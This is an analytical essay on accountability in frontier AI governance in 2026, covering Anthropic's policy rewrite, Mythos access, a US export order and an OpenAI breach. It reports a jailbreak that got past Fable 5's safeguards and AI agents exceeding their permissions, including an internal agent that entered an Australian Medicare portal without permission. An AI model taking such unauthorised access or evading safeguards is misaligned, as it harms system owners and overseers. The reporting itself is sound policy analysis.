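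Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another, more uncomfortable reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. The rewrite removed that threshold. Karnofsky denies that danger from current models prompted the change, which is believable because he had been pushing for it for about a year.

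As his account illustrates, people in any system of self-reporting are less candid when a candid report would have serious consequences for them. Anthropic responded by removing those consequences. It could instead have asked an outsider, who would lose nothing by saying yes, to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations do this kind of review yet.

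The old policy's rules for changing it also applied to replacing it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. The rules did not require Anthropic to consult governments, customers or the public. At least one outsider, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw an early draft of the new policy. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), relaying an article in TIME, reports his view that the shift showed Anthropic needed to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

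Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return. They also complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They still came to view the rewrite more favourably than they had at first, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

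Other critics felt misled. In its 2023 post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety work fell behind its models. A later reviewer of the post on the forum LessWrong called this misleading, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the reviewer did not expect one. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

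The new policy gives outsiders more information but removes a standard they could hold Anthropic to. Under the old policy, releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would have broken a published promise, and a journalist in any country could have pointed that out. Now Anthropic could release the same model with a report admitting that the risk was high, without breaking any promise. This matters most outside the United States, where Grant and Keohane expect reputation to be one of the few things that constrain a firm. The new policy also keeps changing. Anthropic had revised it four times by 8 July, the date of the latest edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

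### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on, for 27 years. Anthropic started Project Glasswing so that the people who maintain such software could repair it before attackers got similar models.

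Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them, and was discussing the model with American officials.

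Foreign banks and regulators wanted to know when they would get access to Anthropic's Mythos. According to sources in Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026), published on 21 April, Anthropic planned to give European banks access within days or weeks. Reuters also reported that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, was already calling for equal access. Four weeks later, European banks were still waiting. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reports that Anthropic would instead brief Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, in his role as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies. The briefing would cover the threats to banks but would not let any bank test its own systems.

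Japan's government asked the United States to let its banks use Anthropic's Mythos model. On 12 May the three largest banks met the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Japan, and his side signalled that it would view the request favourably, according to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The next day, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) cited a source who expected them to have it before the end of the month. They would be the first Japanese companies to get it, according to a Nikkei report cited in Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026). The European Commission pressed Anthropic directly and meanwhile talked to OpenAI. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes how OpenAI offered the Commission a model of its own.

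On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with its partners and the American government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the fullest account of its criteria for choosing them. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, and each maintained software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name the organisations or the countries.

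Ten days later an American order, the subject of the next section, made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its newest models, including Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to use its most powerful model, but on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the agency still had no effective access, as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports. The clearest confirmation of access abroad comes from Britain, where a government AI adviser said in a report carried by Euronext that only a very small number of banks had the model, mainly the British arms of American lenders. The big British lenders had no date for access. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States and was coordinating with the American government to include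 more.

Choosing partners by how many people an attack could reach makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people soonest, but it favours large countries and large suppliers. Bulgaria has fewer than 7 million people, so a firm could run the software of every Bulgarian hospital and still have far less reach than Anthropic estimated for most partners. Bulgarian patients may benefit anyway, because they rely on the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, and the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic gave these patients' interests some weight in its plan, but nobody who represented them helped to draw it up.

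In October Anthropic introduced a more regular way to get access to its strongest models. Security professionals, including an engineer at a Bulgarian hospital, for example, can now apply for one of three levels of access, and existing Glasswing members move to one of these levels. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, although it wrote at the launch that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be better suited to run such work.

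### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The unusual part of its governance is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up in 2023. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect and remove some of the directors, and the plan was for their share of board seats to grow in stages to a majority. The trustees chose Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025.

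Anthropic picked the first trustees. They have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so no outside electorate can remove them. The Trust is supposed to balance the investors' influence, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. The company and some long-standing large shareholders can also go to court to enforce the Trust's terms.

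The Trust at first had little power over individual safety decisions. Under the February policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and then tell the board and the Trust. In April Anthropic let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers. These count as powers of questioning in Bovens's sense. Trustees who disliked the answers could also replace the directors they had elected, which is a serious consequence but a slow one if the model is already on sale.

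### OpenAI's Foundation and its committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which received about a quarter of the company's shares and the sole power to appoint its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have gone to court to stop this, because their offices protect charitable assets. They let it go ahead on conditions, of which these bear most directly on safety decisions:

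- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can order extra safeguards or halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and see its papers.
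- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.

On paper, this is a stronger internal check than Anthropic's because the committee can stop a release without waiting for the next board election. It could have stopped GPT-6 Astra. But when the conditions took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company, so OpenAI's directors were largely supervising themselves. Even two independent directors would be a small minority.

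### Who can enforce a promise to humanity?

The law enforces a charity's mission in a way that is closer to Grant and Keohane's delegation model than to their participation model, in which power-holders answer to those they affect. This is true even when the mission names all of humanity. The public generally cannot sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, so the attorney general does it for them. Delaware has about a million inhabitants and California about 39 million, and both elect their attorney general. The two officials could take OpenAI to court if it broke the conditions, which would benefit the Bulgarian patient, but they owe her no explanation if they decide not to. California's attorney general also secured a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state, which benefits Californians but not her.

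Delaware law gives the intended beneficiaries of a public benefit corporation no right to sue over how its directors balance profit and public purpose. Only shareholders can sue, and in an unlisted company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. Anthropic's most recent funding round valued it at $965 billion, so they would need shares worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic has filed draft papers for a listing. If it lists, a Bulgarian pension fund might be able to sue, although the courts give directors wide latitude.

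### Outsiders let in by the companies

Neither structure gives outsiders a right to examine a decision, so much depends on whom the companies choose to admit. Under Anthropic's February policy, a reviewer receives a nearly unredacted Risk Report and has 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning and on whether the redactions in the public version are fair. The reviewer may criticise Anthropic but may not reveal confidential information or have a financial interest in the company. These are good terms, but the policy requires this review only for a "highly capable" model whose report has significant redactions. Anthropic acknowledged in February that none of its models yet required one.

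After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders investigate what had gone wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, published reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. METR described how about 1,200 AI agents had communicated and gave its own view of what they were trying to achieve. It presumably relied on records that only OpenAI could supply. METR's report gave the public better evidence than the company's word alone, but the investigation came after the damage, and METR had no power to order a remedy.

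In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between developers on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could learn of a release in time to object, which readers of a Risk Report usually cannot. But a company that invites evaluators can also remove them, unless a law or contract prevents it.

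On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a responsible board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The companies also made their commitments only to the United States, so an auditor's warning about risks to Kenyan payment systems would go to American directors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, and Anthropic's policy envisions independent bodies that review developers' safety arguments, at first by agreement. Such a body could compare companies, which an evaluator inside one of them cannot do. It would still need either a legal power to demand documents or members who feared expulsion.

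### The case for company discretion

A defender of the companies could answer that most of this oversight would only get in the way. Developers can act quickly, they understand their models better than anyone else, and they are sometimes more careful than the law requires. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview supports all three claims. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, noted on the day of the announcement that Anthropic was holding the model back to give the software industry time to prepare. No parliament could have passed a suitable law in the few weeks that partners had been using the model. Anthropic also gave up sales and offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, though it probably gained some goodwill and future customers in return.

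The need for speed is a much weaker excuse for the February rewrite. Karnofsky thought the change was urgent and wished it had come sooner, but he had been pushing for it for a year. In that time Anthropic could have published a draft and answered objections before the board voted, without putting anyone in danger.

Anthropic's expertise justifies part of the Glasswing decision. The company knew better than any regulator what the model could do, and could judge whether a partner was able to keep it secure. It knew less about which banks' loss would harm a country most, which central banks study. A developer's engineers also have no special competence to decide whether American banks should have several weeks' head start over European ones, because that is not a technical question.

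Voluntary caution is welcome, but companies can abandon it when it becomes expensive. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier developer will unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI halted training for two weeks and withdrew GPT-6.1, which shows that companies sometimes stop, at least after something has gone wrong. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

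Anthropic could have restricted Mythos on the first day, so as not to slow its response to an emergency, and then asked central banks and cybersecurity agencies in several countries to help choose the next partners. It could also have given reasons to the organisations it turned down. Anthropic did not offer those organisations an outside review in either Glasswing announcement, although Meta has had an outside board to hear appeals against its content decisions since 2020. A bank that wanted Mythos could lobby Anthropic or, as the Japanese banks did, appeal to the American government.

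## The US order that shut off two models worldwide

Japan's banks had asked the US government to help them get Mythos, but that government could also take access away. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners everywhere from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, including Americans, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. This time a government, not a company, had made the decision, so it should have been easier to hold someone accountable.

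### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had launched the models on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards for each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had held back in April. Fable 5 relied on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block answers to requests that look like part of a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the American government and the UK AI Security Institute among those who tried to defeat the safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that American officials had approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign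 military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, for one of them, wrote code showing how an attacker could use it. The government learned of the researchers' report, and at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

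Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence before it exported or transferred either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States unless they were permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff.

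Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Checking people at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that companies build such models into their own software, which may pass on requests from foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by another law firm, Spencer Fane. Willison, whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm. Shutting out Americans was therefore Anthropic's decision, though it is hard to see what else it could lawfully have done that evening. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) adds that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

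### Two accounts of the danger

Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the letter. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not say why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models. Both descriptions are fair, because Lutnick named a type of risk that appears in the export regulations but did not give the facts that made him think it was present. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military uses he had in mind. He also did not explain why a risk from China and Russia required him to exclude Canadians.

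The government did not publish the letter. Commerce has often sent American chip companies private notices of this kind, known as "is informed" letters, to stop sales to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), nobody had used one so broadly before. The public had to piece together the government's case from other people. One was David Sacks, who had already left his job as the White House's AI chief and whose account appears in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, answered questions at a House committee hearing covered by S&P Global (2026).

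| | Anthropic | The government's side |
|---|---|---|
| What could the jailbreak do? | It revealed minor flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could write the same attack code | It could make a cyber weapon work (Sacks) |
| Did officials ask for a fix first? | Neither of its public statements mentions such a request | Yes, and Anthropic refused (Sacks) |
| What evidence did they have? | Amazon's report, which they had at first described only orally | The government's own evaluation of the risks (Kessler) |
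| What was the order for? | Probably a misunderstanding | Keeping the models from foreign military intelligence (Lutnick) |

Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial, and it made the comparison with other models itself. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Kessler did not describe the government's evaluation, so outsiders could not check it against Anthropic's.

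This was especially unfortunate because Anthropic and the government were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. Some people suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. Without published evidence, even an official who had acted only out of concern about hackers could not have disproved this.

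### The models come back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, because he now thought the safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. An annex listed the partners, more than 100 companies and institutions according to a Reuters source cited in the Financial Express. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He did not mention Fable 5. Two weeks earlier he had treated nationality as the danger, but access to Mythos 5 now depended mostly on a person's employer. A Bulgarian engineer at a hospital in Sofia still could not use the model, although a Bulgarian working for a listed company could.

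Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users in every country now have a slightly worse product as part of a settlement between Anthropic and the US government. Lutnick's letter recorded three promises from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

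### Standards, reasons and a hearing

Developers had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. That may be right, but these companies are writing a standard that will be used to judge them, so the public can't learn much from it until someone else approves it.

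In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 18 June 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and what would persuade him to lift the controls. Anyone affected by the order would want to ask roughly the same questions, but members of Congress are much better placed to press for answers than a subscriber in Sofia.

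Amazon got the government's attention before the order, and Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily after it. Customers had no comparable opportunity. Kessler told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Anthropic's formal remedy was to apply for a licence from the department that had just imposed the requirement, so nobody independent would have decided the application.

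Kessler's appearance partly counted as accountability in Bovens's sense. He had to answer questions from elected politicians who disliked some of what they heard, and he was there to discuss his bureau's budget, which requested an increase in enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. But the hearing took place after the models had returned, and he declined to confirm or deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

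### What a court could review

People harmed by an American agency's decision can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency then has to produce the record behind its decision, and the court can overturn the decision if it is arbitrary. But the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment, agency hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions that concern penalties. Anthropic could therefore have demanded a hearing if Commerce had fined it for disobeying the order, but it had no such right to challenge the order itself. The National Academies recount that Congress put a similar exemption in the export law of 1979, so it did not write this one with AI models in mind.

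In Anthropic's other dispute with the government, a court saw the record and could assess the government's justification. The company sued over the February blacklisting, which designated it a supply chain risk, and the government had to submit the material that supposedly justified this. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes that record as "slim". Nobody could use the same law to obtain the record behind the June order.

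Despite the exemption, a court can still hear a claim that an export order violated the Constitution or that Congress never gave the department the power it used, though judges accept the second kind of claim only when the violation is clear. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada, as The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond the export law.

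The argument depends on what counts as exporting a model. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to her home country. This makes sense for an employee who can copy Anthropic's weights, because the weights are the model. A customer who types a question only gets an answer, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover it.

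Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology, and that Commerce might justify a complete ban if Anthropic's filters could not block them. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. It also considers the argument that foreigners could copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, but finds this hard to reconcile with rules that don't cover ordinary software that could be reverse-engineered. On balance the legal basis looks weak, but with so little judicial review, it was enough to keep a model off the market for more than two weeks.

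### Britain, India and the European Union

Legion could at least go to a court in its own country. A Bulgarian or Indian company would have found it harder to sue in an American court, especially on constitutional grounds, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside American territory have no constitutional rights. Most people abroad could realistically only ask Anthropic for help, switch to another model or complain to their own government.

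Their governments had little power either. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, noted that the suspension had affected customers in Britain as well as the United States. According to the Estonian site am.ee (2026), this led him to talk about technological sovereignty, a country's ability to run important technology without depending on others, and he pointed to a British investment of £1.1 billion in AI chips. In India, where companies had only just gained early access through Project Glasswing, Kohli (2026) drew a similar lesson in an opinion piece, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, though she was not speaking for the government. The order also came during the European Commission's slow talks with Anthropic about access for the EU's cybersecurity agency.

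Narayan and Kohli both sought a way to depend less on Washington rather than a say in its decisions. That could work for a large economy in ten years, but Kenya is unlikely to build its own Mythos, and a Kenyan bank that needed help in June finding software flaws could not wait that long.

### The case for letting the government decide

Dario Amodei had himself argued a few days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided that there were protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A defender of the order can go further and argue that if either Lutnick or Amodei has to decide whether a jailbreak is too dangerous to leave online, it seems fairly clear that it should be Lutnick. Americans elected the president he serves and can vote for someone else, but nobody elected Amodei, and Anthropic earns money every day that a model stays on sale.

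The same defender could point out that officials sometimes have to act quickly and keep their reasons secret. If a jailbreak lets strangers attack a power grid, publishing it or inviting comments for a month would be foolish. The order may also have protected people abroad. If Sacks was right about the weapon, even the Bulgarian patient who never used Fable 5 would have been safer with the model shut off.

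I find this persuasive for the first evening, but the controls lasted more than two weeks. In that time, officials could have asked other governments what their experts had found and published a short account that left out the jailbreak. They could have given Anthropic written evidence in confidence on the first day. The democratic argument also depends on Congress, which is supposed to decide what powers an official like Lutnick has, and I doubt it gave him this one.

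Dean Ball's more basic objection, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, is that developers now need the government's approval and nobody knows what they have to do to get it, including the officials who grant it. He expected those officials to keep saying no until they had a standard. Ball agrees that the risks are serious and that the government has to do something about them. He worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and now has a connection to OpenAI, whose views he says the essay does not represent. OpenAI competes with Anthropic but was also facing restrictions by then.

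US officials approved Fable 5 within days, so Ball was too pessimistic about that. But they approved it without setting a standard, which does not help the next developer much. Ball also cites reports that staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of Commerce that tests models, were under orders to stop work for much of the spring. Kessler had named that same centre when the committee asked who assessed the risks. The centre could have assessed them despite such orders, but someone should have asked Kessler how.

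Ball is mainly worried about American companies and the American economy. The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti, in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), writes about what governments owe people in other countries. He thinks states today are more like families in one crowded apartment building than owners of separate estates, because what each one does constantly affects the others. He argues that a government therefore holds its power partly on trust for people outside its borders. It may put its own citizens first, but when a decision affects foreigners, it should listen to them, consider their interests and explain itself. It should also avoid harming them when it can do so without any real loss to its own people.

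On this view, Commerce would have owed foreigners a hearing even if the order was lawful and sensible. It could have consulted the British AI Security Institute in the week after 12 June, since the institute had already tested Fable 5's safeguards and presumably had useful information. It would not have had to consult anyone before 5:21 pm on 12 June, or to consult Chinese military intelligence at all. On 26 June, it would have had to explain why the foreign staff of American companies could regain access to Mythos 5 while hospitals in allied countries could not. It may have had a good reason, such as better security at the American companies.

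The duty Benvenisti describes would be hard to enforce. Most states do not accept that international law already imposes such a general duty, and American courts would be unlikely to apply it to an export order that they can barely review. A government that counts only the effects on its own residents also has little reason to adopt it voluntarily. Still, it would be much easier to accommodate than giving foreigners a vote, and officials could meet most of it by providing an email address for allied agencies and publishing a page of reasons.

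### Pre-release review since June

Ten days before the shutdown order, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. A May draft gave officials up to 90 days with a model. The signed version gives them up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and Alston & Bird (2026) note that the executive order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance clearance.

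After what happened to Fable 5, a developer would find it hard to decline the voluntary route. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had ways to limit a model's spread if they did not follow that route. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Four days later Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help test them, computing power and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, wording that would normally describe licensing.

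This is an improvement in one respect, because officials can ask for a fix before millions of people rely on a model. But officials had also tested Fable 5 before its launch, and apparently approved it, and the order still came three days later. The new scheme does not obviously solve this problem. The tests that decide which models it covers are classified, and Lutnick's final letter promised Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal if he changed his mind. When OpenAI released Astra in September, its president could mention a government review, but a Bulgarian hospital had no way to find out what the reviewers had looked for.

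Members of the House proposed a more orderly approach in July. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). An explicit law would at least settle whether the government has the authority. Congress could also use it to require written reasons and a quick independent review for each order. It could let foreign governments submit evidence too, although American voters have little reason to press for that.

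## Australia questions OpenAI after a breach

Foreign governments had no part in the American order of June 2026, and afterwards they mostly looked for ways to depend less on Washington. Australia had more success holding OpenAI to account later that year. One of the company's AI agents had entered an Australian government website without permission, and on 6 October a senior OpenAI executive apologised and answered politicians' questions at a hearing in Sydney. But the politicians knew about the breach only because OpenAI had told their government, which took the company 83 days.

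### How the news reached Canberra

On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published by the Australian Computer Society, arranges them into a timeline.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some material that was not meant for the public. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

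| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber defence agency | 88 |
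| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has heard by now | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

Some of the later dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), on a site that tracks such incidents. The article gives the delay before the email as 84 days, but counts from an American date to an Australian one.

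The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI was unaware of it for up to 54 of those days. As with the Hugging Face break-in, a duty to report would not have helped during that period, though better monitoring might have. OpenAI then knew about the breach for 29 days without disclosing it, and Australian officials took the last nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office.

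OpenAI's 29-day delay in warning Services Australia is the hardest part to excuse. OpenAI said it wanted to establish the facts before it spoke to anyone. That would be a fair reason for not publishing a full report in August, but it is a poor one for not warning the agency, which could not repair a flaw it did not know about. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours. Even if his figures are rough, a month is a long time to leave a health agency's website vulnerable when a short private email would have been enough to alert the agency.

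Late notice also does damage when nobody exploits the flaw, because whoever decides when to give notice also decides when a forum can start asking questions. In early September Richard Marles, Australia's second most senior politician and then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks, but Marles said Altman did not mention it. Altman may not have known about it. Either way, Marles could not ask about the breach because he did not know it had happened.

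OpenAI sent the five-paragraph email to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public and checks once a day. Independent researchers who find a flaw in a website often report it to an inbox like this one. But OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent, and its chief executive had just met the acting prime minister, so it could presumably have phoned an official directly.

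The Australian side was also slow. Almost 36 hours passed between the email's arrival and the daily check, and then a weekend went by. OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security team, but the agency took 12 days to accept. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

### The other organisations OpenAI warned

Places outside Australia were also affected. OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face break-in, and by 26 September it had warned more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). These included governments, universities and public agencies, partly because a model doing research tends to go to official sources.

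MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI warns organisations on a rolling basis, so they don't have to wait for the whole review to finish. It warns them when a model may have got past security controls or made an online service less available, and when a model's unwanted behaviour has otherwise harmed a website. OpenAI generally withholds the organisations' names to protect them, but they can publish the warnings themselves.

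There are good reasons to withhold the names, mainly that publishing one could lead attackers to a website its owner has not fixed yet. But withholding them also means that a government agency can receive a warning and keep quiet out of embarrassment, and the people whose data it holds will never know. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the other warnings went to an inbox that someone checks once a day. Australians heard about the Australian warning because Albanese decided to tell them.

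OpenAI also decides which incidents deserve a warning. Information Age reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. No Australian agency could repeat it, even if OpenAI handed over the data.

### The hearing on 6 October

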